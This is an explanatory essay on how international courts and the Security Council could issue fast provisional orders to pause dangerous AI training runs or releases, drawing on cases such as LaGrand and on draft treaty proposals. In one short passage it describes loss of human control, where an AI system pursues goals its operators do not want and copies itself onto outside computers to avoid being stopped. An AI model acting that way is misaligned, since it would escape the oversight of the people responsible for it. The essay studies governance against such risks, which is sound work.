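# Fast international pause orders for dangerous AI development

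## What an emergency order is and why one is proposed for AI

In November 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Poland to immediately stop logging in the Białowieża Forest, one of the best preserved natural forests in Europe. The court had not yet decided whether the logging broke EU law, but it reasoned that nobody could undo the felling if it was later found illegal (*Poland must immediately cease its active forest management operations*, 2017).

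International courts can issue temporary orders to prevent harm before they decide a case. Lawyers call these orders "provisional measures", or "interim measures" in the European courts. A pause order for AI would similarly halt a specified training run, deployment or release for a limited time while somebody examines whether the danger is real.

### Why courts give orders before judgment

International courts are slow. An average case at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, takes four years from filing to final judgment, according to the court's 2019 handbook. Many of the things states quarrel over will not last that long if one side is free to act in the meantime. Karin Oellers-Frahm, in *Expanding the Competence to Issue Provisional Measures* (2011), considers temporary protection indispensable because without it a court's judgment can come too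 late to have any effect.

The case of Walter LaGrand illustrates the problem. LaGrand was a German national whom an Arizona court had sentenced to death in 1984. The authorities had never told him that he could contact the German consulate, although the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required them to. Germany sued the United States on the evening of 2 March 1999, the day before he was due to be executed. It wanted the eventual judgment to restore LaGrand to the position he was in before his arrest, which would be impossible if he were dead. So the next day the International Court of Justice, in *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America)* (1999), unanimously ordered the United States to take "all measures at its disposal" to keep him alive until the case was over, but Arizona executed him that same day.

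More than two years later, in *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America)* (2001), the court found, by fourteen votes to one, that the United States had breached the Convention and, by thirteen votes to two, that it had also breached the order, which was a separate wrong. The court held for the first time that its provisional measures are legally binding, stating that the 1999 order "was not a mere exhortation". According to Oellers-Frahm, most legal writers had thought such measures were not binding, partly because the court's statute only lets it "indicate" them. The drafters had chosen that word out of care for state sovereignty and because the court had no means of enforcing its orders.

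A judgment ends the dispute by deciding who was right, after long written pleadings and oral argument. For an order, the court takes a quick first look, usually within three to four weeks. It asks, roughly, whether it probably has power over the case, whether the claim is at least arguable, and whether irreparable harm is close. The order lapses when the judgment arrives, and the court can change it before then. Winning an order does not guarantee winning the case. The British Institute of Human Rights, in *Interim Measures of the European Court of Human Rights*, gives the example of a woman who wanted to use stored embryos against the wishes of her former partner. Provisional measures preserved the embryos while the European court heard her complaint, which she then lost. If somebody had destroyed them first, the hearing would have been pointless.

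States have a serious objection to emergency orders. An international court has power over a state only because the state agreed to it, and the state agreed to a judgment after full argument. Madison Beamguard, in *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, points out that the International Court of Justice instead issues binding orders after a limited review and a one-day hearing. In Ukraine's case against Russia, it granted provisional measures in 2022 and later found that it had no jurisdiction over two of Ukraine's core claims. Oellers-Frahm sets out the usual reply, that a state which accepts a court's power over a dispute also accepts the lesser measures needed to keep the judgment effective.

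That reply works well only if the court turns out to have jurisdiction. Otherwise, the state has had to obey a court whose power over the matter it never accepted. Before 2001 one could answer that the measures were probably only recommendations, but they are now binding. A government ordered to halt its leading AI company's training run would certainly raise this objection.

### The bodies that can issue them

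The practice is older than any of today's international courts. Oellers-Frahm finds support for it in a case from 1906, when arbitrators dealing with a revolution in Honduras, which Nicaragua had allegedly backed, ordered the immediate disarmament of the forces so that their eventual award would mean something. A Central American court acquired a written power of this kind in 1907, the International Court of Justice inherited one from its predecessor, and a long list of other tribunals copied it. A handful of bodies matter most for what follows:

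- The International Court of Justice (ICJ), in The Hague, is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations. Its 15 judges settle disputes between states, so an AI company could neither bring a case there nor defend one.
- The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), in Hamburg, has 21 judges and hears disputes under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. While two member states are still setting up an arbitral tribunal, either can ask ITLOS for provisional measures even if the other never chose it as a court. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *A Guide to Proceedings before the International Tribunal* (2016) gives about a month as the time to a decision. As Nigel Bankes notes in a commentary on one of its orders, the convention also allows measures to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, and not only to protect the rights of the two parties.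 That is an interesting precedent for AI, where many of the people at risk may live in neither country.
- The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints by individuals against European states. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Applying for interim measures*, it orders provisional measures only in exceptional cases, most of which involve a real threat to somebody's life or physical safety.
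- The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in San José, does similar work in the Americas. The treaty article that the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights reproduces lets the court act in cases of "extreme gravity and urgency", and even before anyone has submitted a case to it, if the Commission asks.
- The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, is the EU's highest court. It can back an order with money: in the Białowieża case it threatened Poland with a penalty of at least €100,000 for each day of disobedience.
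- The UN Security Council is not a court. It consists of fifteen states, five of which hold a veto, and it can take decisions that bind every UN member. The UN Charter also gives it a role when a state ignores a judgment of the ICJ.

These bodies normally address governments, so an order about a training run would have to reach the company through the government of the country where the company or its data centres are. The LaGrand order similarly had to go through the US federal government to reach the governor of Arizona.

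### What there would be to stop

A large AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The weights start out roughly random. During a training run, thousands of specialised chips feed examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. Compute is the processing power this takes, counted in operations or in chips. Some chips are bound to fail during a run this large, so the developer regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, from which the run can resume.

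Checkpoints make a training run easy to interrupt. When engineers stop the job, the developer loses the work done since the last save, plus the cost of idle chips and a later finish. But checkpoints also make the interruption easy to reverse. Anyone with the latest checkpoint and enough chips can continue the run in another building or country, and there may be no visible sign that it has resumed. With an order to stop logging, by contrast, people can visit the forest to check whether the logging has stopped.

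Deployment means putting a trained model to use. A developer can use a new model inside the company to write code or run experiments before launching it publicly, and outsiders may not know that it exists. An order that covered only the public launch would not restrict this internal use.

Recalling a model differs from stopping a training run, and its difficulty depends on where the weights are. If the developer keeps them on its own servers and customers only send in requests, it can withdraw the model by cutting off access, although it cannot take back code or instructions that users have already obtained. If it has published the weights for anyone to download, nobody knows where all the copies are. A court could still order the developer to take down the download page, which might slow the spread a little but would not recover the existing copies. An order against such a model is therefore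 last useful before the weights are released.

### Which AI harms are irreversible

Courts treat harm as irreparable when no later judgment or payment could make up for it, which is a separate question from how severe the harm is. Beamguard describes the European human rights court as reserving provisional measures for irreversible situations such as deportations and executions, and excluding property and insolvency claims, which can ruin people but can usually be settled with money.

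By that standard, the public release or theft of a dangerous model's weights is a clear case. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model to remove the developer's safeguards. Neither event injures anyone on the day it happens, but both permanently remove the ability to prevent injuries that may come later. An applicant would have to persuade a court that this loss already counts as harm.

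Loss of human control means that an AI system pursues goals its operators do not want and they can no longer stop it, for example because it has copied itself onto outside computers. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is. If the loss of control were lasting, a later judgment would be useless because nobody could carry it out.

Another danger is misuse that kills large numbers of people, such as an attacker using a model's help to make a biological weapon. The irreversible event in this case is the attack, not the model's existence, so cutting off access to a hosted model could still help after deployment but before the attack. This option is lost once the model's weights are published, because people can then run copies of it themselves.

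Most harms from AI can be addressed after they happen. If a model gives bad advice about a contract, rejects loan applicants unfairly or reproduces somebody's copyrighted work, a court can order correction or compensation, even if slowly. Large job losses would be far more serious, but governments could still respond afterwards with money and policy. Some other harms are hard to undo. Nobody can make leaked medical records secret again, and a country will rarely rerun an election that a flood of fake videos has tipped. Even so, these harms seem weak grounds for halting a training run, because a narrower order, such as one to delete the records or take down the videos, would usually address the problem more directly.

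A pause also does harm, though money can repair most of it. In the logging case, Poland wanted the European Commission, which had brought the case, to deposit 3.24 billion złoty (about €757 million) as security against the cost of stopping. The court refused because it saw no reason to expect that the EU would be unable to pay compensation if it had to. Stopping the logging risked a loss that could be compensated, while continuing it risked an irreplaceable forest. The argument for AI pause orders rests on a similar imbalance, but the comparison is imperfect. A developer that stops for three months may permanently lose its lead to a rival that carries on, and if the pause delays a medical discovery, some patients will die waiting for it.

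### Why the question is live in late 2026

Developers release new models every few months, while states take years to negotiate a treaty. Some AI companies and governments have called for a slowdown but have not settled who could order one or how. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, somebody needs to work out the details beforehand. The ICJ could answer Germany within a day because Germany and the United States had already joined a treaty that appeared to give it jurisdiction, and because its rules already let it act without a hearing. Nothing comparable exists for AI. No international court or council has ever issued a pause order for an AI system, so any account of how one would work has to draw on proposals and on cases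 about other subjects, such as executions and forests.

### From alarm to lifted order

An AI pause order would have to get through a series of steps, and a failure at almost any of them could leave the dangerous work going:

1. Somebody notices a danger, and a state or another applicant takes it to a body with power over the country concerned.
2. The applicant shows enough to justify an order.
3. The body makes up its mind even though experts disagree about the danger.
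4. It does so before the run finishes or the weights get out.
5. It writes an order that names exactly what must stop and what would allow work to resume.
6. The government and the developer obey, or they do not.
7. Outsiders check that the work has really stopped.
8. If it has not, other states or the body itself apply pressure or penalties.
9. The body lifts the order, or lets it expire, once it knows enough about the danger to decide what should happen next.

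## Who could order a halt, today and under proposed agreements

An applicant that wants to stop a training run needs a body with authority over the country where the run is taking place. Companies in the United States and China do most of the work on the most capable models, and almost no existing court or council could order either government to halt a run. The courts have adequate powers to issue orders, but both states have avoided the jurisdiction of most of them.

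### Consent and the International Court of Justice

A state can give the ICJ the consent it needs in three ways. It can file a declaration under Article 36 of the court's statute, accepting the court's jurisdiction in advance over most disputes with other states that have done the same. It can join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about it to the court. Or it can agree to a single case, even after the other side has filed it.

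Once the International Court of Justice has a case, Article 41 of its statute lets it indicate provisional measures to preserve the rights of either side. In the *LaGrand Case* (2001), the court held that these measures are binding. Much of the argument was about translation. The United States relied on the English text, which uses "indicate" and "ought" and later refers to the measures as "suggested". The French text, which was the original in 1920, has "doivent être prises", or "must be taken". Because both texts have equal authority, the court applied the usual rule for treaties whose language versions conflict, and chose the meaning that best fits the treaty's purpose. An order that a state was free to ignore would defeat the purpose of the statute, which is to let the court settle disputes by binding decisions, and of Article 41, which is to prevent either side from undermining the decision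 in advance.

The United States also pointed out that Germany had filed after office hours, some 27 hours before the execution, and that the federal government shares power with the states. The court agreed that Germany's timing was open to criticism and that American officials had been under great time pressure. But it reviewed what the State Department, the Solicitor General, the governor of Arizona and the US Supreme Court had each done, and concluded that they had not taken every step open to them. The court would have taken the time pressure into account if Germany had asked for compensation, but Germany asked only for a finding that the United States had broken the order.

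Two dissenting judges raised concerns that also apply to AI. Thomas Buergenthal thought the court should have refused to rule on the breach of the order, because Germany had filed too late for the United States to be heard. Shigeru Oda feared that accepting such cases would lead states to withdraw their consent to the court's jurisdiction. That happened with the optional protocol to the consular convention, which Germany had used to bring its case. The United States left the protocol in 2005, after Mexico had used it to win a case about Mexican nationals on death row. A government that expected a pause order could likewise withdraw from any clause that exposed it to one, provided the withdrawal took effect before anyone filed a case.

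Sudan ran into the consent problem in 2025, when it accused the United Arab Emirates of supporting a militia that was killing members of the Masalit people in West Darfur. It asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) for provisional measures under the Genocide Convention. Both countries belong to the convention, and its Article IX sends disputes to the ICJ. But when the UAE joined in 2005, it entered a reservation stating that it did not accept Article IX. Sudan argued that the reservation was too vague to exclude the court, and that if it did exclude the court, it undermined the whole convention. In *Sudan v. United Arab Emirates* (2025), the court found that the wording was clear and that a reservation about how to settle disputes does not affect the duty not to commit genocide.

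The judges said they were "deeply concerned about the unfolding human tragedy", but they rejected the request by fourteen votes to two and struck out the whole case by nine votes to seven. Because they found no jurisdiction, they did not rule on whether the Masalit were in danger. They added that the UAE must still obey the convention whether or not a court can hear a complaint about it, but this did little to help Sudan. The process took two months. A state that asked the court to halt a training run would fail for the same reason if the country hosting the run had not consented to the court's jurisdiction, even with overwhelming evidence that the run would end in catastrophe.

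### An American run and a Chinese run

Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The United States ended its acceptance in the mid-1980s, during a case Nicaragua brought over American support for rebels there. The People's Republic of China has never accepted it. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration of acceptance in force.

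An applicant would therefore need a treaty clause that gives the ICJ jurisdiction, and the likely ones are unavailable. Both countries have reservations to Article IX of the Genocide Convention, and in the Sudan order the court cited a 1999 case in which it had given effect to the American reservation. The Biological Weapons Convention would be the natural treaty if the fear was that a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, but it has no clause referring disputes to the court, and complaints under it go to the Security Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a dispute can go to the ICJ only if both sides agree.

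Germany, Japan and some other US allies could try to bring a case against the United States under old commercial treaties that contain ICJ clauses. Nicaragua relied partly on a treaty of this type in its own case. The applicant would have to argue that a training run in Texas breaches a promise about trade, shipping or investment. A creative lawyer might get that argument through the court's initial review, but this seems unlikely, and an ally would have to be very frightened to try. It is even harder to find a basis for a case against China. China belongs to the World Health Organization, whose constitution has an ICJ clause, but nothing in that constitution obviously forbids a dangerous training run.

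A training run in another country might be easier to bring before the court. Dozens of states, including Germany, Japan and India, accept the court's general jurisdiction with various exceptions, and another state that has also accepted it could sue one of them. The suing state would need to identify a legal duty that the run breaches. No treaty regulates training runs, so it would probably rely on the customary rule that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states.

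The UN General Assembly could also ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on what states owe each other when companies build dangerous AI. The request would not need US or Chinese consent. But an advisory opinion is not binding, and the court does not order a halt while it prepares one.

### From the government to the company

Even if a court had jurisdiction, its order would go to a government, which might reply that a private company was doing the training. International law has a fairly good answer to this objection. In its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the ICJ held that a state can be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. This duty of due diligence requires the state to use the means it has with the care that the risk calls for. A state does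 not breach the duty merely because harm occurs.

The opinion concerns greenhouse gases and draws on long-established law about environmental damage across borders. No court has yet extended it to AI. Extending it seems fairly natural where a model developed in one country could cause deaths in another, but a government could object that the court relied on an agreed scientific account of the harm from climate change, and that no such account exists for a model that has not finished training.

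Domestic law may be the bigger obstacle, at least in America. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), which grew out of Mexico's death-row case, the US Supreme Court held that the ICJ's judgment was not by itself enforceable in American courts, and that the president could not make Texas comply without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to obey a pause order would therefore need a statute allowing the government to stop a private company's computers. Without one, the company could sue and might well win. The Chinese government faces fewer such obstacles.

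### The law of the sea and the Security Council

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is the main exception to the pattern of states choosing which courts they accept. Any state that joins accepts compulsory settlement of most disputes about the convention. If the two sides have not chosen the same court, the dispute goes to arbitration. Until the arbitrators are in place, a request for provisional measures goes to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) if the two sides cannot agree on another court or tribunal within two weeks. Before ordering measures, ITLOS must find that the arbitrators would probably have jurisdiction and that the matter is too urgent to wait for them. States must comply promptly with any measures it orders.

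The United States has never joined the convention. China joined in 1996, and in 2006 it excluded every category of dispute that members may exclude, including disputes about military activities and sea boundaries. Disputes about marine pollution remain open, but training runs have very little to do with the sea. A Chinese company has put a data centre on the seabed off Hainan, and a neighbouring country could conceivably complain about the warm water the centre releases. Any order would protect the water, and the company could move the computing work to a data centre on land.

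The convention is more interesting as a model for an AI treaty. China and well over a hundred other states accepted compulsory emergency orders because the convention also gave them things they wanted, such as fishing and seabed rights. An AI treaty that offered access to chips or advanced models might persuade states to accept similar orders, though it would have to offer something else to countries that already have both.

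The UN Security Council can act without a clause in an AI treaty. Article 40 of the UN Charter lets it call on the parties to a situation to comply with provisional measures, which keep the situation from getting worse while the Council considers stronger steps such as sanctions. As with a court's order, the measures do not prejudge who is in the right. The Council used this power in 2006 to demand that Iran suspend uranium enrichment. It would ordinarily have to find a threat to the peace first, but it has interpreted that phrase broadly. It found in 2014 that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat, so a dangerous AI system could presumably qualify.

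A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on measures under Article 40. The United States and China could therefore each veto an order against one of their own country's training runs. If the permanent members agreed, the Council could order a halt in almost any other country within days. This makes it a plausible tool for stopping a third country from catching up recklessly, but it could not stop either of the two leading countries unless that country wanted to be stopped.

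### Proposals for a power to halt

The earliest detailed scheme mostly left governments out. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, proposed that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers are told and pause related work. They resume once they have analysed the problem and put adequate safeguards in place. The paper describes four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the next, developers agree among themselves to pause together, and in another they share a single auditor who tests all their models. The law requires the tests and the pause only in the strictest version.

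In this scheme, evidence about a particular model triggers the pause, and a court would also want to see such evidence. But the scheme binds only the companies that sign up, except in its legal version, and it works only if the tests can find the danger and the developer runs them honestly. Alaga and Schuett also expected trouble from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

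Later proposals put governments in charge. Two of them come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all mental tasks) with current methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes an "Off Switch" from a "Halt". The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world stop frontier AI on demand. The Halt is a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems, which could last for decades, until researchers can justify confidence that work can resume without catastrophe.

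The distinction is useful because people who disagree about the Halt might still agree on the Off Switch. Somebody who thinks AI will probably be fine can still want governments to be able to stop it if that turns out to be wrong, and Barnett and Scher add that the same machinery would help against terrorism and other security threats. As a plan for emergency orders, though, their proposal is at an early stage and consists largely of a list of about 400 research questions. An order would depend on the answers to some of them, such as what emergency response plan governments should have, which chips they would need to monitor after a halt, and how far a halt has to be international. The proposal names no body that would make the decision. The machinery would also create a risk of its own, because whoever can switch off everybody's AI has considerable power over them. Barnett and Scher rate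 the risk of the world getting stuck under a bad regime as medium in the scenario they favour.

The "Compute Pause Button" proposed by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) has a more specific trigger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes blocking training runs that use more than a set amount of compute, and mentions 10^25 operations as one figure regulators have discussed. It rejects tests of dangerous capabilities as the main trigger because a test can only look for dangers that somebody has thought of. Compute is a cruder measure, but a regulator can estimate it before the run begins.

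Any fixed compute limit goes out of date as developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limit using broad tests of ability, lowering it when a new model matches the previous best with less compute. Governments would apply the limit through export controls, licences, registers of chip ownership, and chips designed not to exceed it. The rules would cover chip makers, data centres and anyone who buys large amounts of compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not settle which international body would hold the power, and they do not assume that the political will exists. Despite the name, most of what they describe is a permanent limit rather than a way to halt a particular training run that looks dangerous.

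### The draft with an actual pause order in it

MIRI's other proposal is a complete draft treaty, and it contains the closest thing yet written to a fast international pause order. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would create an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, and a technical body under it. The treaty would bind member states, each of which would have to control the companies on its territory.

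The draft treaty prohibits new training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of older models above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval, and smaller ones are unrestricted. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the prohibited level by mid-2025, so the treaty would end frontier training as companies now practise it.

Pause orders apply to the approved runs. The developer's government must report such a run beforehand and hand over the training code and data for review. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve it in writing. During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body can order a pause of that run, or of a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe.

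Under the draft, either country can prevent a run from starting by withholding its inspector's signature. But each of the Executive Council's two members can also veto any decision of the technical body, and that appears to include a pause order. China could therefore keep an American run from starting, but if the run went wrong halfway through, the United States could veto the order to stop it. Permanent members of the UN Security Council can block action against themselves in the same way. The draft justifies its veto rules on the ground that no agreement will work without both countries, and that neither would join one it could not control. That is probably true, but it makes pause orders weakest against the most important runs.

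Another provision partly makes up for this. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can change the compute limits immediately, without asking the Council. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. By lowering a limit, one official could quickly forbid a whole class of runs, including harmless runs of the same size as the dangerous one. This power is much like a court's provisional measures, because it is fast and temporary and someone else makes the lasting decision.

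Under the draft, an ordinary pause has no fixed end, and the developer has no court to appeal to. A government that complains about another's conduct must get an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days, after which the matter goes to the Executive Council. Because the Council acts by consensus, an accused superpower could apparently block a finding against itself. The remaining recourse would then be a clause allowing states to take "Protective Actions", which can be as severe as sabotage and military strikes on data centres.

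The other large gap is deployment. The draft concentrates on preventing the creation of dangerous models, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the use of finished ones would need more invasive measures. The draft therefore offers little help to a state worried about a model already on a company's servers.

The drafters acknowledge that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI, surrender America's lead and expose commercial and state secrets to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing ahead is worse. They estimate that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. They also admit that the political will does not exist, and sketch a slower route that begins with joint declarations and advance notice of large training runs, and adds binding limits and the power to pause near the end.

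### Standing limits and quick orders

Most of these proposals concern standing limits, which define in advance what developers may not do. A pause order responds to evidence about one run or one model. People in the debate tend to call both a "pause", but they need different institutions. A limit requires somebody to choose a number and check compliance, while a pause order requires somebody to receive the evidence, judge it quickly and have the authority to act on it while others disagree.

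A halt order cannot replace a limit on training, because a large data centre could pass the limit before the order was issued. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, at realistic but optimistic speeds, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. At the same speed per chip, a data centre with 100,000 of them would pass 10^24 in just under three hours. Even an order issued within a day, as the ICJ's was in LaGrand, would come too late. If that level of training is dangerous, the only way to prevent it is to require permission before the run starts.

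A run a hundred times larger would take the same data centre about twelve days, which leaves time for a fast order. An order can also address dangers that a compute limit misses, such as a modest run that produces an unexpectedly dangerous model, or a finished model that its developer is about to release for download. A sensible regime would therefore probably include both a compute limit and fast orders. There is currently no international limit on training runs that a fast order could supplement, and a body that had to invent a rule and apply it in the same week would look arbitrary to the state receiving the order.

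### The politics of slowing down in 2026

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other on September 12, 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity.

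Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that each of these companies could have slowed its own work at any time. The companies argue that a developer that slows alone just falls behind, so they want to act together and, to some extent, under government rules. Sceptics can point to the companies' financial interests, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would hold off this year while it continued its safety work. Within days, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split in the industry over the idea of a joint slowdown.

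In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that politics is slow, comparing it to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Amodei notes that in four years AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to producing most of the leading AI firms' software. The mismatch between the speed of politics and the speed of AI is a good argument for giving some body emergency powers in advance. It is also a reason for caution about how that body would use them, because officials who understand the technology poorly could stop the wrong thing. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, took the executives' warnings as grounds for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

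The antitrust problem that Alaga and Schuett foresaw arose almost at once. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Paying customers do lose something if companies agree to improve their products more slowly, and a cartel could easily use "safety" as an excuse. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could talk about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A pause order would largely avoid this problem, because a company has a much better defence if it stops on its government's orders than if it stops by agreement with its rivals.

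Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Supporters want the ban in place before anyone builds such a system. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. The bill has not become law, and it could not stop a training run in China if it did. But a law of this kind might give the US government the domestic legal authority over developers that *Medellín* suggests it would need to carry out an international order.

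Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office listed its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The list does not include a power to halt a run, though disclosure would help with the first step towards any order, because a state needs to know about a danger before it can complain. Large countries might sign such a compact, but they could do so without giving anything up.

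The American government's position is the most immediate obstacle to an international halt order. President Trump pushed back against the September proposals, and Huamani and Chan write that the White House does not want the United States to lose its edge over China. Earlier, in September 2025, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The administration's case has some merit. If the United States obeyed an order and China cheated, China would gain the lead, and Washington trusts the Chinese government even less than it trusts American companies.

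China has been more supportive of international institutions, at least in its public statements. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and an action plan published alongside the proposal called for common safety standards and help for developing countries. The plan included no power to stop a member's training run. China's record of reservations to treaty clauses that give international courts jurisdiction suggests that it would resist such a power, and American controls on chip exports give it reason to suspect that any pause would keep it behind the United States.

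## What an applicant must prove

A state that finds a court that may have power over the country hosting a dangerous training run must then persuade the judges to act before they have properly heard the case. Article 41 of the ICJ's statute allows provisional measures if the court "considers that circumstances so require", but does not say which circumstances those are. The judges have therefore developed five conditions, and they grant a request only if it meets all of them.

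### The five conditions at the International Court of Justice

The applicant must first show prima facie jurisdiction, which means that on a quick look the court probably has power over the case. It must point to a treaty clause or declaration that both states have accepted, and to a disagreement that seems to fall under it. Quazi Omar Foysal's *Pick and Choose at the ICJ* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) traces the requirement to the cases that Britain and Germany brought against Iceland in 1972. According to Beamguard, the early court left it to the respondent to show that jurisdiction was clearly missing, and first insisted that the applicant supply a basis in 2008, when Georgia sued Russia. The requirement is still fairly easy to meet. The court issued orders for Georgia in 2008 and for Qatar against the United Arab Emirates in 2018, but later found that it had no jurisdiction in either case.

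The rights the applicant wants to protect must also be plausible. This condition dates from *Belgium v. Senegal* in 2009. Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, whose victims accused him of torture. The court said it should order measures only if the rights claimed were "at least plausible", and found that Belgium's were, because they rested on a possible interpretation of the Convention against Torture. Judge Christopher Greenwood later put the standard as "a reasonable possibility" that the right exists and applies to the case. A commentary in Völkerrechtsblog notes that the full court has since followed him in equating plausibility with possibility.

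The applicant must show a link between the right it claims and the measure it requests. A state that claims a right to be safe from a dangerous model could ask the court to keep the model's weights from getting out, but not to make the developer share its profits. *The LaGrand effect* (Saengkrai and Yüksel, 2026) finds this requirement clearly stated in an order from 2008, while Foysal finds it a year earlier. Lawyers have written little about the requirement, and some doubt that it adds anything to the other conditions.

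The applicant must then show a risk of irreparable harm to its rights. Saengkrai and Yüksel point out that nobody can take "irreparable" quite literally, because a court can put a price on almost any injury. The test is whether money would be a poor substitute for the right itself, as it is for a life. Evidence about the applicant's country must bear on the rights in the case.

Urgency means a real and imminent risk that the harm will occur before the final judgment. Foysal traces the modern form of this condition to *Finland v. Denmark* in 1991. Denmark was building a bridge across the Great Belt, a strait between two of its islands, and the bridge would have been too low for the drilling rigs that Finnish shipyards delivered by sea. The court refused to stop the construction because it expected to give judgment before the bridge blocked the strait, but it warned that Denmark was building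 at its own risk.

Urgency can also disappear if the respondent makes a promise. Belgium lost its request in 2009 because Senegal assured the court that it would not let Habré leave the country while the case was pending. In 2024, after Ecuadorian police had raided the Mexican embassy in Quito, Ecuador promised to protect the embassy and its staff. The court treated this promise as legally binding and saw no remaining need for an order. A government that wanted to keep a training run going could make a similar promise, for instance that the developer would not publish the weights before the judgment.

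Beamguard argues that the court has never set a clear standard of evidence for urgency, so neither side knows how much it has to prove. This criticism seems right, and it also applies to most of the other conditions. A government's lawyers can read every order since 1951 and still be unsure whether three leaked documents would be enough evidence.

### From an arguable right to an arguable breach

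Plausibility is the condition that lawyers argue about most. The dispute began in earnest in 2006, five years after LaGrand had made the orders binding. Argentina wanted to stop Uruguay from building pulp mills on the river they share. Uruguay's lawyers argued that the court should refuse if the claim looked legally hopeless, and Argentina's replied that the court had never applied such a test. The judges avoided the question and refused the request for lack of urgency. Judge Ronny Abraham thought they would have to answer it eventually. He reasoned that a court that can bind a state must check whether the claim has any merit before restricting what that state may do.

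In Habré's case in 2009, the court considered only the law when it applied the test. Massimo Lando's *Plausibility in the Provisional Measures Jurisprudence of the International Court of Justice* describes how the test became stricter, so that the respondent's alleged conduct must also be capable of breaching the right the applicant claims. Beamguard dates the change to 2016, when the court looked at the facts as well as the treaty before protecting a mansion on the Avenue Foch in Paris that Equatorial Guinea claimed was part of its embassy. A year later the court refused part of a request by Ukraine because Ukraine's claims about the financing of terrorism were not plausible.

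The Gambia met the higher standard in 2020 in its case accusing Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. The judges relied on UN reports and resolutions documenting atrocities there, as well as the wording of the Genocide Convention. By November 2026 the court had decided the case itself. *The World Must Act to Deliver on the "World Court's" Rohingya Ruling* (Khin, 2026) reports that the court found Myanmar had committed genocide, which agreed with its initial assessment.

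In 2023, however, when Canada and the Netherlands accused Syria of torture, the court went back to asking mainly whether the right had a basis in law. Saengkrai and Yüksel think it switches between the two approaches partly because of what the lawyers in each case argue. They advise applicants to bring some evidence, just in case.

Beamguard argues that the court should settle on the stricter version, mostly because a weak test lets states use the court for political effect. There is a good argument for this, since a binding order based on a weak claim harms the state that has to obey it. But the stricter test suits cases like the Rohingya's, where UN investigators had been collecting testimony for years. It is much harder to meet when the respondent holds nearly all the evidence. That would be normal for a training run, because the test results are on the developer's computers and the developer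 has little reason to share them with a foreign government.

### Refusals that skip some of the conditions

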